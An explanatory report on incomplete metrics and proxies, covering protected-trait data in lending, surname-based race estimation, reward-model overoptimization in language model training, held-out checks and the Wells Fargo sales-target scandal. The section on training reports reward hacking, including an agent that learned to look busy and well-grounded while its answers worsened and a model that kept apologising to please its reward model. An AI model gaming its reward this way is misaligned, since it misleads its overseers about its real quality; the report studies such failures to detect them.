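Often an employer wants a fact that the law bars only as a guide to something it is allowed to measure directly. A gap of 1.25 seconds between scans matters to Amazon because rushed workers may put items in the wrong place. Amazon could instead check a random sample of shelves for misplaced items. A warehouse manager who fears theft could track stock losses and limit who can enter the room with the phones.

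The drawback is that employers see the result only after making the decision. A paid trial period helps if early mistakes do little harm, but employers shouldn't wait for a result where one failure could be terrible. Laws usually make exceptions for such jobs. The American laws on criminal records, for example, don't apply to jobs where another law requires a background check, such as childcare and policing.

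#### Using totals

An employer may not need to know about individuals. The director could run an anonymous survey on stress four times a year and see results only for groups of at least ten agents. If the evening shift reported high stress, she could add staff to it. She still couldn't tell which agent needed an easier day, and in a small team she might be able to work out who gave which answer.

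She should keep the survey as a held-out measure. If supervisors earned a bonus for low stress scores, some would pressure their staff to give cheerful answers.

#### Asking later

Where the law only delays a question, such as one about criminal convictions, the employer can ask it at the permitted stage. Asking after a conditional offer works best, because an employer who then withdraws the offer is rejecting a particular person, who can object that the conviction is old or unrelated to the job.

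Employers who have to wait for information still have a motive to guess it, such as the warehouse manager's $19. Her company could make guessing harder by having someone else hide names and addresses before she chooses whom to interview. She might still guess from gaps in employment, so the company would also need to decide in advance which qualifications count. It could also charge the cost of late rejections to a central budget, so that she gains nothing by avoiding them.

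#### Leaving the criterion out of the reward

Sometimes every measure an employer can lawfully use in place of a fact the law keeps from them is worse than no measure. If the director gave lighter work to agents with many sick days, she would favour people who had caught the flu over those who came in exhausted. If she paid supervisors for keeping sick days low, ill people would come to work.

She can leave stress out of the reward and still protect agents from it. She could give every agent ten minutes away from the phone after an abusive call, and let anyone ask for an hour of simpler calls without giving a reason. Some agents would ask when they were just bored, so she might limit each person to a few of these hours a month.

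## Protected traits that the law keeps out of the data

A car-loan company may want to know its applicants' race to check that race makes no difference to who gets a loan, but American law generally stops it from asking. The company can count loans, profits and missed payments, but not how often it turns away Black applicants, so any target it sets leaves out equal treatment.

Deleting race from the records doesn't stop a model from using correlates such as addresses, and it can hide problems that an organisation could fix. *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues, 2020) describes a healthcare model that predicted worse outcomes from sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, for people who spoke English as a second language. Staff traced part of the problem to a lack of Spanish-language material about the infection. They wouldn't have known to look for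 a cause if the language field had been deleted.

### American rules on lending

| Loan | May the lender ask about race? |
|---|---|
| Mortgage | It must |
| Car loan or credit card | Only as a voluntary question, to check that it is obeying the law |
| Small-business loan | It must, from 1 January 2028 |

*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) explains that credit card and car-loan companies have to show that they don't discriminate by race, but can't require applicants to state their race. If they ask as an optional question, they must make sure applicants understand that the answer won't affect the decision.

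The small-business requirement comes from a rule that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal regulator of consumer lending, finalised in 2026. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes a scaled-back small-business lending rule* reports that lenders will submit their first results in 2029, 19 years after Congress ordered the collection. The final rule largely follows a 2025 proposal but leaves out the more detailed racial and ethnic categories that consumer groups wanted.

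A second CFPB rule gives lenders less reason to examine such data. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, used to cover disparate impact. Under this doctrine, which underlies the *Griggs* ruling, a neutral rule can be unlawful even if nobody intends to discriminate. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) explains that the CFPB removed disparate impact from the regulation, effective 21 July 2026, but courts may not accept the CFPB's reading of the Act. Intentional discrimination remains illegal, and a separate law, the Fair Housing Act, also covers mortgages.

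### European rules and the 2026 change

Article 9 of the GDPR bans organisations from processing "special categories" of personal data unless an exception applies. These categories include ethnic origin, religion, health, political opinions and sexual orientation, but not age or sex. Explicit consent is one exception, and a law that serves a substantial public interest can create another.

The EU's AI Act included such an exception for detecting and correcting bias. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) replaced it with a wider one.

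| Who may process sensitive data to find and correct bias | Original Act, Article 10(5) | Since the Omnibus, Article 4a |
|---|---|---|
| Developers of high-risk systems, such as tools that score borrowers or job applicants | Yes | Yes |
| Organisations that use high-risk systems | No | Yes |
| Developers and users of other AI systems and models | No | Yes |

The processing still has to be "strictly necessary". Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) notes that the European Commission proposed the looser standard of "necessary", but the Parliament and the Council both rejected it.

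The Omnibus also delayed the main duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the system. The exception would have been delayed too if it had stayed in Article 10. Lawmakers moved it to a part of the Act that already applies so that developers could start looking for bias before they have to.

Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the text of the law, which sets these conditions:

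- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, can't do the job.
- The organisation limits re-use of the data and applies strong security, including pseudonyms.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents it.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to it.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends.
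- Its records explain why it needed sensitive data.

A bank that uses a credit-scoring tool can now rely on this exception, but Article 4a does not require the bank to look for bias. The bank still has to obtain the data. If its staff decide on loans without AI, the exception does not apply.

EU data protection authorities raised concerns about this part of the proposal in January 2026, according to an article on Mondaq. EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, objects in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that the final law weakens or complicates the safeguards for sensitive data.

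### Estimating race from a surname and an address

American lenders and regulators who lack answers about race often estimate it. Their usual method is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). Census data show how common each racial group is among people with a given surname, and where members of each group live. BISG combines the two with Bayes' rule:

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σₖ P(k | s) × P(g | k).

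Here r is a racial group, s the surname and g the area, and the sum runs over every group k. The formula assumes that, within a racial group, people's surnames are unrelated to where they live. This assumption can fail, for example if relatives settle near each other.

The table works through one applicant with invented figures.

| Group | Share of people with this surname | Members per 100,000 who live in this area | Product | Estimated probability |
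|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 40% | 6 | 2.4 | 77.4% |
| White | 50% | 1 | 0.5 | 16.1% |
| Other | 10% | 2 | 0.2 | 6.5% |

The products add up to 3.1, and dividing each by 3.1 gives the last column. Based on surname alone, the applicant is most likely white, but the address makes it much more likely that they are Black.

An analyst can apply a threshold to these probabilities or use them as weights. With a 50% threshold, this applicant counts as Black, while with an 80% threshold the analyst leaves them out. With weights, the applicant counts as 0.774 of a Black applicant, 0.161 of a white one and 0.065 of one from another group.

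### How the estimates misstate a gap

Chen and colleagues show how both methods can go wrong. In their examples, a lender receives 100 applications from each of two groups, A and B. In the richer of two neighbourhoods, 70 applicants belong to A and 30 to B, and in the poorer one, 30 belong to A and 70 to B. The analyst knows only each applicant's neighbourhood, so a 50% threshold labels everyone in the richer one as A and everyone in the poorer one as B.

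The first two rows below use their examples, and the third uses an invented lender that discriminates directly. Each figure is A's approval rate minus B's, in percentage points.

| What the lender does | True gap | Threshold | Weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everyone in the richer neighbourhood and nobody in the poorer one | 40 | 100 | 40 |
| Approves 70% of A and 80% of B in the richer one, and 20% of A and 30% of B in the poorer one | 10 | 46 | 18.4 |
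| Approves 60% of A and 40% of B in both | 20 | 8 | 3.2 |

When approval depends only on the neighbourhood, the threshold exaggerates the gap because it labels B's successful applicants as A and A's unsuccessful ones as B, while weighting estimates the gap correctly. But when the lender discriminates directly, both methods miss most of the gap because approval is only weakly related to neighbourhood.

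For weighting, Chen and colleagues prove that with enough data the error in the estimated approval rate of group u approaches

−E[Cov(1ᵤ, Y | Z)] / P(u).

The term 1ᵤ equals 1 for members of the group and 0 for everyone else, Y equals 1 for an approved application, and Z is what the analyst knows about the applicant. The error is zero if approval is unrelated to race among people with the same Z. With direct discrimination, the covariance in each neighbourhood is 0.7 × 0.3 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.042. Half the applicants belong to A, so the error is −0.042 / 0.5 = −0.084, and the estimate of A's approval rate is 51.6% instead of 60%.

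Chen and colleagues then tested both methods on about 17 million mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 in which applicants had stated their race. Thresholds overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones. Weighting understated them because most people lived in areas where lenders approved white applicants more often than their Black or Hispanic neighbours. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased the share of applicants left out from 6.5% to 63%.

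The public records contained no surnames, so the test used location alone and doesn't show how large the errors of full BISG would be. The true gap lay between the two estimates for these mortgages, but it can lie well outside them, as it does for the lender that discriminates directly. A company that also sells mortgages could test its estimates on those customers first, although its car-loan customers may differ.

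### The dispute over car loans

In December 2013, the CFPB and the Department of Justice ordered the car lender Ally to pay $80 million to borrowers over discriminatory pricing. Chen and colleagues put the total at $98 million, which includes a penalty. The CFPB had used BISG to estimate which borrowers belonged to minority groups.

Critics cited studies in which the method overstated gaps, and Republicans in Congress called it junk science. In 2018, Congress overturned the CFPB's guidance on this kind of car loan.

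Chen and colleagues' results support one of the critics' points, that thresholds can greatly exaggerate a gap. But an exaggerated gap may still be real, and their results don't show how large the gap at Ally was. They say they do not aim to criticise estimates of race in general. Weighting would not have solved every problem either, because a regulator that sends out refunds has to decide whether each borrower is eligible and can't treat anyone as 0.774 eligible.

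### Why practitioners lack the data

Andrus and colleagues interviewed 38 people from 26 organisations, most of whom worked on fairness in AI systems or knew the relevant rules. Almost all described access to demographic data as a significant barrier. Companies that collected their own data nearly always had data on age and gender, but few practitioners outside employment, healthcare and some financial services had data on race.

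Only some of their reasons were legal prohibitions.

| Reason | What practitioners described | What might remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | US lenders can't require applicants for most consumer credit to state their race | A change in the law |
| Caution | Lawyers worried that the data would leak or end up in a lawsuit, and companies feared bad publicity | Clear guidance, and legal protection for companies that test |
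| Cost | Better data took too long, cost too much or didn't improve the company's main targets | A budget, and a manager responsible for equal treatment |
| Convenience | Teams tested for gender bias because they already had gender | A decision about which groups matter, made before looking at what data exist |

Few of them saw the GDPR as a complete ban, but many said that companies avoided collecting special categories of data on a large scale because of the risk. Some companies began limited collection once the public was paying attention to bias in their services, which suggests that the law had not forbidden it.

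"Legal said no" may mean that a lawyer found a rule against collecting the data, or that a lawyer thought the company was safer not knowing. Anyone diagnosing an omission should therefore ask which rule the lawyer cited.

Caution can still be a reasonable response to the law. If a company finds a gap and has no plan to fix it, the finding could help someone sue. Practitioners were more confident in American hiring, where employers collect race and gender for official forms and have a rule of thumb that there may be a problem if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of another's.

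Andrus and colleagues don't report how many organisations gave each reason. They found many participants through their own contacts, and 80% worked in the United States. The interviews took place before the EU widened its exception, so European companies may now have fewer legal obstacles.

### Ways to audit without holding the trait

Some American financial companies withhold data on race from the people who build their models. A compliance team with access to that data tests each finished model and sends it back if it discriminates. This makes equal treatment a held-out measure, but the developers may not learn why a model failed.

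Other methods keep the trait further from the company, or collect it from fewer people.

| Method | Who learns an individual's race | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary question | The company, or a separate team within it | Few people answer, and they may not be typical |
| Trusted third party | The third party | It may have no power to fix what it finds |
| Encrypted totals | Nobody | People still have to answer |
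| Consenting sample | The auditor | Small groups give imprecise results |

#### Voluntary questions

A participant from the financial industry told Andrus and colleagues that response rates to optional surveys were incredibly low. A low rate matters most when the people who don't answer had different results from those who do. Suppose a lender approves 60% of white applicants and 50% of Black applicants, then asks about race after its decision. If 10% of rejected Black applicants answer and 20% of everyone else does, the lender will see a 67% approval rate among the Black applicants who answered and wrongly conclude that Black applicants do better than white ones. Asking before the decision would avoid this error.

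Some healthcare staff think of a question about protected traits as a request for a donation, like giving blood. Thinking of it this way may help if the organisation explains what the data are for and later publishes what it found.

#### A trusted third party

A university or charity could collect applicants' race, match it with the lender's decisions and report only the gap between groups. Applicants may trust such a third party more than they trust the lender. But Andrus and colleagues warn that the third party also takes on hard questions, such as which groups to compare and how to fix a gap, and may leave them unanswered. In the EU, an organisation that relies on Article 4a has to keep the sensitive data from other parties. Read literally, that condition could stop it from giving the data to an outside auditor, so a third party might need people's explicit consent instead.

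#### Encrypted totals

Two organisations can count answers without either of them seeing one. In a simple version, an applicant's phone records 1 if she is Black and 0 if she isn't. If her answer is 1, the phone might pick the random number 5,812, send it to the lender, and send −5,811 to an auditor. Each number is meaningless alone, but together they add up to 1. The lender and the auditor each add up their numbers for all the approved applicants, and the sum of their two totals is the number of approved Black applicants. Doing the same for all applicants gives the approval rate. (Real systems use arithmetic that wraps round at a large number, so that the size of a share reveals nothing.)

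The two organisations must not pool their individual numbers, and they should refuse to calculate totals for very small groups, since the total for a group of one is that person's answer. Encryption also can't correct false or missing answers.

A related approach estimates how common a trait is in a group without deciding who has it. *Measuring Fairness Under Unawareness of Sensitive Attributes* (2021) develops methods for this. Some of the practitioners thought group estimates might avoid part of the offence and intrusion of guessing each person's race, but these estimates can still be wrong.

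#### A consenting sample

A company could instead pay volunteers to state their race and let an auditor run their details through its model. Some companies in the interviews had collected race this way for user studies, with informed consent and strict legal review. The sample has to be fairly large to measure a gap in approval rates precisely. If the true rates are 60% and 50%, sampling 400 people from each group measures the gap only to within about 7 percentage points. Measuring it to within 2 points takes about 4,700 people from each group.

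The company may be able to test for direct discrimination without knowing anyone's race. It can submit identical fictitious applications under typically Black and typically white names, as Agan and Starr did with employers. This would detect a model that reacts to names, but not one that rejects everyone from a mostly Black neighbourhood. I would start with this test because it is cheap and doesn't expose anyone's data, then use a consenting sample to look for what it misses.

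### The case against collecting such data

Records of people's race or religion can be used to persecute them. Dutch population registers recorded religion before the Second World War, and the German occupiers used them to find Jews. A company is more likely to leak such records or use them for other purposes, and a few of the practitioners doubted that their own employers would use the data only for fairness work.

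The results can also do harm. During the COVID-19 pandemic, opponents of collecting racial data argued that it would encourage people to blame disadvantaged communities for health inequalities unless there was a commitment to reduce them. Crude categories are another problem, because a form with six boxes for race may combine groups that a company treats quite differently.

Supporters of collecting data on protected traits can reply that leaving race off a form does little to stop a lender that wants to discriminate, since the lender can guess race from surnames and addresses. The omission mainly hinders lenders that want to check their own decisions for discrimination. This argument is good for race in the United States, but weaker for health or sexual orientation, which are harder to guess.

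Safeguards such as the EU's reduce the risk but make checking for bias somewhat harder. If a bank deletes the data after correcting a bias, it may have to ask people for the data again to check whether the next version of its model has the same bias.

Andrus and colleagues want organisations to set a clear goal first, give a team the power to act on the results, and involve the people whose data they use. They do not recommend simply making the data easier to collect. Under their approach, the car-loan company could decide in advance how large a gap would make it change its model, who would make the change, and when it would delete the answers. If nobody there will agree to act on a gap, asking applicants about their race exposes them to a risk with no benefit.

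## Using a specification that is known to be incomplete

The hotel manager can question her housekeepers and the car-loan company can run an audit, but their specifications will still leave something out. The designer then has to decide how hard to let the agent optimise, what to check meanwhile, and when to change the specification. These decisions depend on each other, since a designer who checks every week can let the agent optimise harder than one who checks once a year.

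### Limiting the pressure

With a cap, the reward rises with the proxy up to a limit and then stops rising. With a threshold, anyone who reaches a certain level gets the same fixed reward. Stopping early means ending the optimisation while results are still good, for instance by cutting a training run short or offering a bonus for only three months.

A cap suits a proxy that helps at first and does harm later. For the support worker with competing tasks, a bonus of 1.08 for closing calls lowered the value of her work from 40 to 33.5. If the same bonus ended at 4.5 units of effort on calls, she would stop there, and her work would be worth 40.2. The company can therefore get the bonus rate badly wrong and do little damage, as long as the cap is roughly right. It could estimate the cap from how many calls its most careful agents close. A cap reduces output wherever more is better, as it was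 at Safelite.

Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, recommends limits of this kind, because salespeople with a fixed target have less reason to steal credit or pester customers. He also warns that limits don't always remove the pressure to cheat, that people may relax once they reach the target, and that a limit can turn into a target. For example, when airlines had to log their crews' hours to comply with a legal maximum, they tried to schedule crews as close to the maximum as possible, so crews may now work more than before.

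Thresholds also put the most pressure on people just below them. An agent who needs two more closed calls to earn a $100 bonus has a much stronger reason to hang up on a customer than one who earns $2 a call.

### How far training can go before quality falls

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured where quality peaks in language models. Human labels were too expensive for this, so they used a large reward model in place of human raters. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its labels, optimised against each proxy, and recorded the large model's score, which they called the gold score.

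They optimised in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, training changes the model itself. They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the answers have moved from the original model's. The gold score followed

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

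Here α sets the early gain, and β sets how fast the proxy's errors reduce it. With best-of-n, the gold score peaks at d = α/(2β), and the gain falls to zero at twice that distance. With reinforcement learning, the gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, then tested its predictions up to n = 60,000.

Larger proxies and more data gave better results, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than guessing. The usual penalty for moving away from the original model had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early, though Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on their settings.

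The gold score was itself a reward model's output, so performance on a criterion it omitted could have fallen sharply without changing the curves. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their set-up does not capture any gap between the raters' labels and what people really want. If training also harms criteria that the gold score omits, true quality will peak earlier than these curves suggest.

#### Later results

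*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on comparisons. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* cites work from 2025 in which quality can improve steadily, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, rather than rise and then fall. A proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount does no harm, because it still ranks the answers correctly.

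Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. They found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on the KL divergence. The limit should therefore grow with log M, so ten times as many comparisons justify raising K by only about 2.3. By this formula, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases the achievable gain by about 40%. The formula fitted their experiments over that range well, though log M without the square root often fitted almost as well. They have yet to test it with human raters or by training a language model. It also assumes that the raters' choices reflect true quality apart from random noise.

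Three other reports from 2026 compare a training reward with a separate measure of quality. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, trained models on checklists and had a stronger AI judge grade their answers to new questions. *Better Call Reward* (2026) covers a legal reasoning model, and *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes an agent that learned to look busy and well-grounded while its answers got worse.

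| Training run | Training reward | Separate measure of quality |
|---|---|---|
| Medical checklists | Rose to 72% on the new questions | 31.2% at step 240, about 28% at step 600 |
| Science checklists | Stayed high | 67.5% near step 200, about 46% at step 600 |
| Legal reasoning | Rose from −0.35 to −0.09 | 50% at step 15, 33% at step 45 |
| Question-answering agent | Rose to about 0.50 | 26.8% around step 500, 19.9% around step 1,000 |

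A developer can't rely on another project to decide when to stop training. The legal model was already getting worse in the first tenth of its training, while the medical model improved for 240 steps.

Yang, Guo and colleagues also tried leaving a random 30% to 50% of each checklist out of the reward at every step, so that no single trick was rewarded every time. On the science questions, this raised the final score from about 46% to about 53%. Stopping the ordinary run near its peak would have given about 67%, but finding the peak requires a separate measure of quality.

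### Checking with a held-out measure

A held-out measure usually costs too much to apply to everything, which is often why it isn't used as the reward. The stronger judge in the checklist study cost 20 times as much as the one used in training, so it graded answers only once every 20 steps. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends checking the final system with held-out human judgements, even if its reward is high. The support desk could use follow-up calls to a random sample of customers as its held-out measure.

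The number of customers to phone depends on the smallest fall worth detecting. If p₁ is the share of problems solved before the bonus and p₂ the share afterwards, the number of cases needed in each period is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed (the significance level), and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of that size (the power). For a fall from 80% to 70%, n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.01, or about 290.

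| Fall in solved problems | Cases to check in each period |
|---|---|
| 80% to 60% | 80 |
| 80% to 70% | 290 |
| 80% to 75% | 1,090 |
| 80% to 78% | 6,500 |

At ten minutes each, 290 checks take about 48 hours. The director has to do the first 290 before the bonus begins so that she can compare later results with them. Only customers who answer count toward the 290, and if the unhappiest customers are the hardest to reach, a larger sample won't correct the bias. Checking 290 customers is enough to judge the desk as a whole, but judging each of the 12 agents as precisely would take about 3,500 checks per period, so the survey is much better suited to judging the formula than individual agents.

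AI developers can often manage with fewer cases, because they can ask a model the same questions before and after training. *Better Call Reward* did this with 320 legal questions. After training, 141 of the model's answers had changed from right to wrong, and only 4 from wrong to right.

#### Keeping it out of the reward

If agents earned money for good survey answers, some would coach customers on what to say. The company may decide that paying for lasting repairs is worth that risk, but it would then need a different measure to check the new reward. Manheim describes a similar change in a British reading test for six-year-olds, which its developers meant to identify children at risk of falling behind but which soon became a way to grade teachers and schools.

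The director can act on the survey by lowering the cap or rewriting the formula. But choosing between formulas by their survey results is still a weak form of optimisation, like choosing a chatbot by its thumbs-up ratings. She should therefore occasionally use a different check, such as listening to 20 complete calls without a checklist. Listening this way is also her best chance of noticing a criterion nobody has listed.

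#### Warning signs

Some signs of trouble are cheaper to watch for than a full survey:

- The proxy rises while the held-out measure stalls or falls.
- Cases with high proxy scores no longer tend to be the good ones. In *Better Call Reward*, the correlation between the training reward and accuracy stayed near zero.
- One surface feature spreads. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), the reward model had learned to overrate apologies, and the language model kept apologising until training collapsed.
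- A quick reviewer credits work that a careful one rejects. Late in the medical run, the training judge accepted about 40% of criteria that the stronger judge did not.
- Nobody can explain how the top scorers do it.

The last sign is easy to miss because a high score looks like success. *Signaling and meaning in organizational analytics* describes Beta Corp., a company where workers secretly gamed a score called TechMetric. Managers praised people whose scores rose and sent low scorers to learn from colleagues who were heavily gaming the metric.

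### Revising the specification

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell extended their model of an incomplete reward to a designer who regularly reviews it. At each review, the designer looks at the state of the world and then keeps the reward, changes it or switches the agent off. The choice depends on each attribute's sensitivity,

(∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ),

which is the utility gained per unit of resources spent on that attribute. Suppose the designer rewards the J most sensitive attributes and values them correctly. By Theorem 3, any gain in reward is then also a gain in true utility, as long as the state stays close enough to where it started. Before it moves too far, the designer works out the sensitivities again and updates the reward.

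In the recommendation feed, an attribute's sensitivity is 1 divided by twice its level. Revenue and engagement quality started at level 1, with a sensitivity of 0.5, while diversity and well-being started at level 7, with a sensitivity of only 0.07, so the designers were right to reward the first two. When all four levels were 5, all four sensitivities were 0.1, and the designers should have switched the agent off.

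Limiting the agent's effect on everything else gives a stronger guarantee. The designer rewards only the most sensitive attribute and the least sensitive one, and has the agent hold the others constant. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that repeating this leads to the best possible state. In the feed, the designers could first reward revenue and diversity, which moves the state to (5, 1, 5, 7), and then engagement quality and well-being, which moves it to (5, 5, 5, 5). Utility rises from 16 to 18 and then to 20. Neither step ruins any attribute, because the one that loses resources is part of the reward.

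These results need diminishing returns and several other assumptions, which are demanding in practice.

| Assumption | What it would mean at the support desk |
|---|---|
| The agent lowers an omitted attribute only to raise a rewarded one | Staff neglect hard problems only to close more calls |
| The agent changes the world slowly compared with the time between reviews | The director reviews the formula before habits change much |
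| The agent does not interfere with revisions | Staff don't hide results to protect a generous formula |
| The designer knows how much each attribute matters now | The director can judge solved problems and stress as well as calls |
| For the stronger result, the agent can hold other attributes still | Staff can close more calls without affecting anything else |

Without the first assumption, the model doesn't guarantee any gain, and the only safe choice is to switch the agent off immediately. The fourth is the hardest to meet, because nobody can work out the sensitivity of a criterion they haven't thought of. The results therefore apply more to criteria that designers know but can't fit into the reward than to criteria they don't know about. They also support making small changes and reviewing them often.

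#### Retraining a reward model

For language models, revising usually means collecting new human comparisons and retraining the reward model. Gao and colleagues estimated that splitting the same amount of optimisation into k rounds adds βd log k to the gold score, so the second round adds 0.69βd, the third 0.41βd and the fourth 0.29βd. The estimate assumes that α and β stay the same between rounds. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* also reports that retraining slows the decline but helps less each time. If raters keep overlooking a criterion, the new comparisons will omit it too.

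A revision can address the wrong fault. The developers in *What Broke & Why* doubled the maximum length of the agent's output, but the collapse came back because the structure of the reward was causing it.

#### Manheim's design process

Manheim sets out six steps for designing a metric:

1. Understand the system, including what causes what and who is affected.
2. Identify the immediate and longer-term goals.
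3. Decide which properties matter most: availability, cost, immediacy, simplicity, trust, fairness and resistance to corruption.
4. List possible measures and what each one fails to capture.
5. Plan how to use them, and imagine how they could fail.
6. Set a date for routine review, and name other events that would trigger one.

The advice in these six steps is drawn from examples in many fields, and nobody has tested the steps as a whole. It covers problems that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model excludes, such as a committee whose members want different things or staff who think a metric is unfair. Under their model, the review date should also depend on how fast the agent can change things. The director might review her formula every three months, and immediately if the survey shows a ten-point fall.

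#### What revision costs

Each revision makes the target less stable. Agents who learn a new formula every quarter can't plan, and may suspect that the company changes it whenever they start earning well. Announcing in advance when the formula will be reviewed, and what would trigger a review, should help.

People will also learn to game the new version. Manheim notes that a new source of data can delay this, but may fail in ways that are harder to foresee. Every version also needs checking. If the director changes the formula four times a year, she needs about 1,160 checks a year, or nearly 200 hours of work, to detect a ten-point fall under each version. Changing several things at once would save some of that work, but she wouldn't know which change had caused the result.

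### When to drop the metric

Manheim advises against using a metric when the harm from bad incentives exceeds the benefit of better ones, or when measuring costs more than it could gain. In practice, a designer should consider dropping a metric if the held-out measure falls even under a low cap, if people game each version before anyone can check it, or if there are too few cases to check. A desk that handles 100 calls a quarter would need almost nine months to collect 290 cases, and the harm might already have happened by then.

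A company can stop rewarding a metric and still measure it. Manheim suggests using performance measures to find people who are doing well and ask them to mentor those who are struggling. Given what happened at Beta Corp., a manager should watch how the top scorers work before asking them to mentor anyone.

The alternative is to pay a fixed wage and rely on a supervisor's judgement. This works best when the supervisor reads or listens to a random sample of the work and has to give reasons for the judgement. For an AI system, the equivalent is to go back to the last version that did well on the held-out measure, stop training on the faulty reward, and have people review the outputs where a mistake would do the most harm.

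## The Wells Fargo sales targets as a worked case

Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, gave its branch staff targets for the number of products they sold. Thousands of employees met the targets by opening accounts that customers had not asked for, and the bank dropped the targets in October 2016.

Two sources show how the targets worked. Wells Fargo's independent directors published the *Sales Practices Investigation Report* in 2017, after their lawyers interviewed 100 people and searched more than 35 million documents. In a February 2020 settlement, the bank admitted the facts in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*.

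### What the bank counted and paid for

Wells Fargo's Community Bank, which ran the branches, relied on cross-selling, or selling more products to existing customers. A savings account, a debit card and online bill payment each counted as a product. Wells Fargo told investors that it sold people what they needed. As evidence of success, it published the average number of products per household, which was 6.16 at the end of 2013.

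Carrie Tolstedt, who led the division from 2007 to 2016, and her head of planning, Matthew Raphaelson, set yearly sales goals for the regions, and managers passed these down to branches and staff. People at the bank called many of the plans "50/50 plans" because leaders expected only half the regions to meet them. Each year's goal also built on the previous year's sales, including unused accounts. Staff who had opened such accounts to meet one year's goal therefore had to open even more to meet the next.

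In early 2012, a branch banker who met the minimum requirements could earn these quarterly bonuses for sales:

| Average qualifying sales a day | Bonus |
|---|---|
| About 9 | $250 |
| About 11 | $500 |
| 13 | $800 |

Bankers could also earn money for profit and customer survey scores. For district managers, sales made up a third of the requirements for a bonus. After 2010, sales goals affected performance ratings too. Witnesses told the directors that the bank sometimes moved or dismissed people who missed their goals, but the investigation did not establish how many.

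The bonuses seem to have mattered less than the pressure. Managers received daily sales rankings, and some phoned their branches several times a day. In Los Angeles, branch managers had to run between rows of costumed colleagues and write their sales on a whiteboard. The directors' lawyers read 1,341 records of staff who had left over misconduct. These staff often blamed sales pressure but seldom mentioned bonuses, though the lawyers did not choose the records at random, and staff may have preferred to blame their managers.

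### What staff did

Some staff forged signatures or used customers' personal details to open accounts and order cards. Bankers often got credit for a new account only if it contained money, so some moved money into it from the customer's existing account, a practice called simulated funding. Others sold unnecessary accounts to relatives, and one branch manager's teenage daughter had 24 accounts.

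| What | Number | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Deposit accounts possibly opened without consent | 1,534,280 | May 2011 to July 2015 |
| Credit card applications possibly made without consent | 565,443 | May 2011 to July 2015 |
| Possibly unauthorised accounts in a later, wider count | 3.5 million | January 2009 to September 2016 |
| Staff referred for investigation | Over 23,000 | 2011 to 2016 |
| Staff dismissed | About 5,300 | January 2011 to March 2016 |

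The first two figures come from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's *Consent Order* (2016). Wells Fargo published the wider count in August 2017, after refining its method and extending the review to over 165 million accounts, according to Fox Business' *Wells Fargo's Sales-Scandal Tally Grows to Around 3.5 Million Accounts*. The figures are estimates of accounts that customers may not have authorised, so some were probably genuine. They exclude accounts that customers agreed to but did not want. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (2016), which supervises national banks, listed selling unwanted accounts as a separate offence.

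In September 2016, Wells Fargo agreed to pay $185 million in penalties: $100 million to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, $50 million to Los Angeles and $35 million to the Comptroller's office (Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, 2016). On 21 February 2020, it agreed to pay another $3 billion to settle criminal and civil cases. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the bank admitted to creating false records and to identity theft as part of an agreement that deferred prosecution for three years.

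### Diagnosing the omissions

The table applies the four diagnostic questions to five criteria that had no direct effect on the sales count. Neither document describes a law that stopped the bank from measuring any of these criteria, so a legal barrier was not the reason the sales targets left them out.

| Omitted criterion | When leaders knew of it | What the bank measured | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
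| Customers use the product | By 2002 | Whether new accounts received money | Lack of care |
| Customers consent to it | By 2002 | Confirmed violations, and later signature rates | Reliance on dismissals, then lack of care |
| Customers need it | By 2004 | Nothing reliable | Measurement difficulty |
| Staff can do the job without undue pressure | By 2002 | Staff turnover | Lack of care |
| Customers don't pay for unauthorised accounts | May 2015 | Nothing until 2015 | Ignorance, perhaps partly by choice |

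#### Use

In 2002, the Community Bank began tracking its funding rate, the share of new checking and savings accounts into which customers put more than a trivial amount. The rate fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012, then rose above 95% by 2016. Since the bank had this figure, neither ignorance nor measurement difficulty explains why an unused account could count as a sale.

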